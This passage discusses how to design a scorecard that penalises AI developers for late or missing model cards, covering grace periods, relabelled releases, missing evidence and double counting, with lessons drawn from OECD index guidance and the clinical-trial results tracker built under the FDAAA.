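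The OECD recommends testing an index by changing the indicators, weights and method of combining them, and reporting each ranking with its range of uncertainty. A rater who published only a score of 0.38 for Grok 4 would hide how much that score depends on the rater's own choices.

### Testing the rules

A sound penalty should meet at least four requirements. A company that never publishes a card must not score better than one that publishes late, a one-day delay shouldn't lower a score by a whole grade, companies shouldn't be able to improve their score by relabelling a release, and the score should be fair to companies that release often.

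None of the rules above scores an omitted card higher than a late one, but scoring them equally is also a problem. With a 30-day cutoff, the rating would have given xAI no reason to publish on day 42. Wan and colleagues suggest that major developers try to avoid particularly low rankings but lack incentives to be highly transparent. If they are right, distinguishing a late card from a missing one matters more than making fine distinctions among good cards.

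A scorecard can break this requirement even with a good timing rule if it leaves unanswered indicators out of the average. Suppose a company scores 0.8 on each of nine indicators, and the tenth is its card. Publishing a card worth 0.38 lowers its average to 0.76, while publishing nothing leaves the average at 0.8 if the rater skips the blank. The training slides *Step 3 (Part II): Missing data* (Domínguez-Torreiro, 2019), from the European Commission's research centre, call this "shadow imputation", because skipping a blank has the same effect as filling it with the average of the company's other scores. The slides describe it as the default among people who build indices, and warn that it may encourage countries not to report bad results.

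Under both all-or-nothing rules, a company loses all its credit if it publishes one day after the deadline, which is the release date under one rule and the cutoff under the other. The OECD notes a similar criticism of thresholds in general, that a country 25% above the average and one 300% above it can both be classed as "above average". On the 90-day line, each day of delay reduces the score by 0.011, or about a tenth of a point if cards carry ten points. On the 30-day line, the reduction is three times as large. Converting the total into a letter grade brings back some of the problem, because a tenth of a point can still change a company's grade, so the rater should print the number as well.

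A modified 90-day line does better on both requirements. A company keeps full credit during the seven-day grace period, after which the credit falls in a straight line to 0.2 on day 90 and stays there until the cutoff. Before accounting for content, Gemini 2.5 Pro would keep 0.86 and Grok 4 0.66. A card published on day 200 would keep 0.2, so even a very late company would gain something by publishing. The floor of 0.2 is arbitrary and leaves a small drop at the cutoff, but a higher floor would give companies less reason to hurry.

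No timing curve can stop developers from relabelling releases to score better, because the label can affect the date raters count from and which releases they count. If raters counted from general availability, the "experimental" label would gain Google 0.24 of timing credit on the 90-day line and all of the timing credit under the release-day rule. If they accepted "not a frontier model" as a reason to drop GPT-4.1, OpenAI's average for its two launches would double. Counting from first public access and expecting a safety document for every public release would remove both advantages.

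### How another field tracks overdue reports

Medical researchers have been tracking overdue reports for years. A 2007 US law known as FDAAA requires the sponsors of certain clinical trials to post their results on a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, within a year. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can fine sponsors who don't. AllTrials, a campaign for the publication of trial results, launched a public tracker in February 2018, according to RAPS (2018). Its founders complained in an open letter that the FDA had not issued any fines.

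The Bennett Institute's *About the FDAAA Compliance Tracker* explains how the tracker's builders at the University of Oxford settled most of the questions that a rater of model cards faces.

| Question | The tracker's rule | Nearest equivalent for cards |
|---|---|---|
| Which trials owe results? | Those the law covers, which the team infers from public registry data | The rater decides scope from launch announcements |
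| When does the clock start? | At the last visit for the trial's main outcomes, even if other follow-up continues | First public access, even if the model is still a preview |
| Is there a grace period? | 30 days after the one-year deadline | Seven days after release |
| Can a sponsor get more time? | Yes, with an official certificate; the team assumes the full two extra years | A date that the company announces in advance |
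| Do results published elsewhere count? | No, not even in a journal | A blog post or page of test scores doesn't replace a card |
| What if a sponsor cancels its submission? | The trial gets its own "overdue" label | The company withdraws a card |

To guard against relabelling, the tracker's team also ignores a trial's stated recruitment status unless the sponsor withdrew the trial before enrolling anyone. If the sponsor has given only an expected completion date, the deadline runs from that date. The tracker's front page, the Bennett Institute's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, has separate labels for "reported" and "reported (late)", so a trial whose results are published late is no longer marked overdue but is still marked late.

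In *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre analysed the 4,209 trials whose results were due by 16 September 2019. Sponsors had submitted results for 2,686 of them (63.8%), but only 1,722 (40.9%) on time. A rater who checked only whether results existed at the cutoff would get the first figure, and one who applied a strict deadline would get the second. The 964 late reports account for the whole difference of 23 percentage points. The median time from completion to submission was 424 days, 59 more than the law allows.

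Sponsors reported much more often as the deadline approached, even though DeVito and colleagues could find no public record of the FDA enforcing the rule, under which they estimated it could have collected more than $4 billion in fines. So a deadline may influence behaviour even when nobody collects fines, which is encouraging for raters, who can't impose them. But overdue trials were more likely to stay unreported if they had a commercial sponsor. That is consistent with the worry that an all-or-nothing deadline leaves sponsors little reason to publish once they have missed it, although in theory the threat of daily fines should have given them one.

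Scope can also make a large difference, as the trial data show. FDA (2026) put the share of trials without results at 29.6% among those highly likely to fall under the law. *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities* (2026), by the trial transparency campaign group TranspariMED, compares this with 21.5% in an independent tracking tool. TranspariMED blames the difference on a badly written law, which forces the FDA to check each trial's files to find out whether the law covers it. Two careful counts of the same problem can evidently differ by eight percentage points, even before penalties are chosen.

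The FDA's penalties come in steps, and a sponsor can correct the problem at each one. On 30 March 2026 the agency sent messages to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials, asking them to comply voluntarily. The next step is a warning called a pre-notice. FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* counted 232 of these since 2013. A formal notice follows, and the sponsor then has 30 days to correct the problem before it may face a fine, according to the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page on enforcement. The FDA also considers any correction when deciding on a fine. The maximum is now $15,107 a day, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FDA sends notices to more than 2200 sponsors*.

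In practice the later steps are rare. The FDA's page lists eight formal notices and no fines, and Russo (2026) reported two more notices from October in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*. Holly Fernandez Lynch of the University of Pennsylvania thinks the agency should impose fines. TranspariMED's founder, Till Bruckner, expects the March messages alone to prompt the release of hundreds of missing results, because simple nudges from regulators have worked in Europe.

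It is hard to tell how much the public tracker has achieved. In 2019 DeVito and colleagues found that compliance had been flat for over a year, with 36.2% of due trials unreported. The 2026 figure is lower, at 21.5%, but sponsors have had seven more years to file old results, and the two figures may not cover the same kinds of trial.

A rater of model cards could easily copy the first step by writing to a company as soon as its card is late and publishing the reply. Copying the 30-day correction period would be a mistake, because trial sponsors have already had a year before that period begins.

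The tracker has two advantages that AI raters lack. Sponsors enter their dates in a public registry and are legally responsible for their accuracy, so software can do most of the checking. The law also prescribes a standard format for results. Even so, DeVito and colleagues checked only whether results were on the registry, so a thin report would have passed.

### Rate and count

A company that releases often has more chances to miss a deadline. Suppose one company has two lapses in 20 releases and another has one lapse in two. Counting lapses makes the first company look twice as bad, although its lapse rate is 10% and the second company's is 50%. The OECD requires this kind of scaling for comparisons between large and small countries, and the same reasoning applies to companies.

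The count is still worth printing because each omitted card leaves one model's users without information, whatever the company did for its other models. An older version of the trials tracker, preserved as RealKM's *Who's not sharing their trial results*, ranked the major sponsors with the most unreported trials and listed each sponsor's number of unreported trials, total eligible trials and percentage missing.

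Rates are unstable when there are few releases. DeVito and colleagues' main ranking covers only the 13 sponsors with more than 30 due trials, and a longer list in their supplement goes down to sponsors with ten. Few AI developers would qualify even for the longer list in a single year. Google released seven general-purpose Gemini models through its API between February and early September 2026, so one lapse would have changed its rate by 14 percentage points. Reporting that result as "six of seven" would be more honest than reporting it as "86%".

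A simple average over releases also lets a company dilute a missing card with cards for minor releases. *Measuring What Matters* (Mushkani) presents an index of how far outsiders can shape AI development, and scores each company as the plain average of its systems' scores. If a card scorecard did this, a company could omit the card for its flagship, publish short addenda for nine minor updates and still score 90%. Counting the flagship as five releases would lower that to 9 out of 14, or 64%. The choice of five is a judgment, and the rater should make it before seeing the results.

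### Missing evidence and double counting

Raters can justify giving a company a zero for publication when its card is missing, but a zero for biological-risk testing is a guess, because the company may have run the tests without publishing the results.

Statistical methods for filling gaps are little help with the guess, because most of them assume that whether a value is missing has nothing to do with the value itself. The OECD gives a case where this assumption fails, in which high-income households are less likely to report their income, and notes that no statistical test can detect this pattern. Companies with alarming results may likewise be the least willing to publish them, so filling their gaps with the average of rivals' results would overrate them.

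Leaving such companies out would be no better. As a rule of thumb, Domínguez-Torreiro suggests excluding a country unless at least 65–75% of its indicators have valid data. That is sensible when data are missing because a country's statistics office is weak. But a company controls most of what outsiders know about it, so excluding it would let it escape a bad grade by withholding information.

Mushkani handles unknowns by publishing three scores. The lowest treats every unknown as zero, the middle one averages only what is known, and the highest treats every unknown as full marks. Mushkani also reports the share of indicators with evidence. For buyers and safety-critical uses, Mushkani recommends the lowest score.

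The ranges can be very wide. In the pilot results, OpenAI has a middle score of 0.32 with evidence on about 40% of indicators, and Anthropic has 0.20 with about 28%. If the evidence were spread evenly over the index's four parts, OpenAI's range would run from about 0.13 to 0.73 and Anthropic's from about 0.06 to 0.78. These ranges accurately reflect the missing evidence, but they overlap too much to rank the two companies. A scorecard that has to produce a ranking will need to score missing items as zero, and it should mark which zeros mean "not published" and which mean "no evidence found".

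Zeros are also a problem when several have the same cause. The OECD points out that if two indicators measure the same thing with weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, that thing really has a weight of *w*₁ + *w*₂. If a scorecard gives ten points for the card and five each for severe-risk tests, societal risks and adversarial testing, a company that omits its card may lose all 25, although the rater meant to deduct ten for the omission.

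A thin card has the same problem. On the 90-day line, Google's first Gemini card would lose 6.8 of the ten card points, partly because it lacked results on those three subjects. On a strict reading, it would then lose the other 15 points for the same gaps. The total loss of 21.8 points is only 3.2 points smaller than the loss for publishing nothing.

Overlap between measures isn't always a mistake. The OECD cites two measures of business readiness, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website, which had a correlation of 0.88. The OECD leaves open whether such measures should get less weight, since they may still capture different things. Failing to publish and failing to test are also different lapses, so a company guilty of both should lose more points than a company guilty of one.

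Capping the combined loss, say at 15 points, would limit the penalty, but a company that had reached the cap could withhold other evidence without losing more points. A better remedy is to have each indicator measure one thing. The card indicator should include content only if nothing else in the scorecard measures it. If something else does, the card indicator should use timing alone. Google would then lose 2.4 points for its delay and 15 for the missing results, 17.4 in all, while a company with no card would still lose 25.
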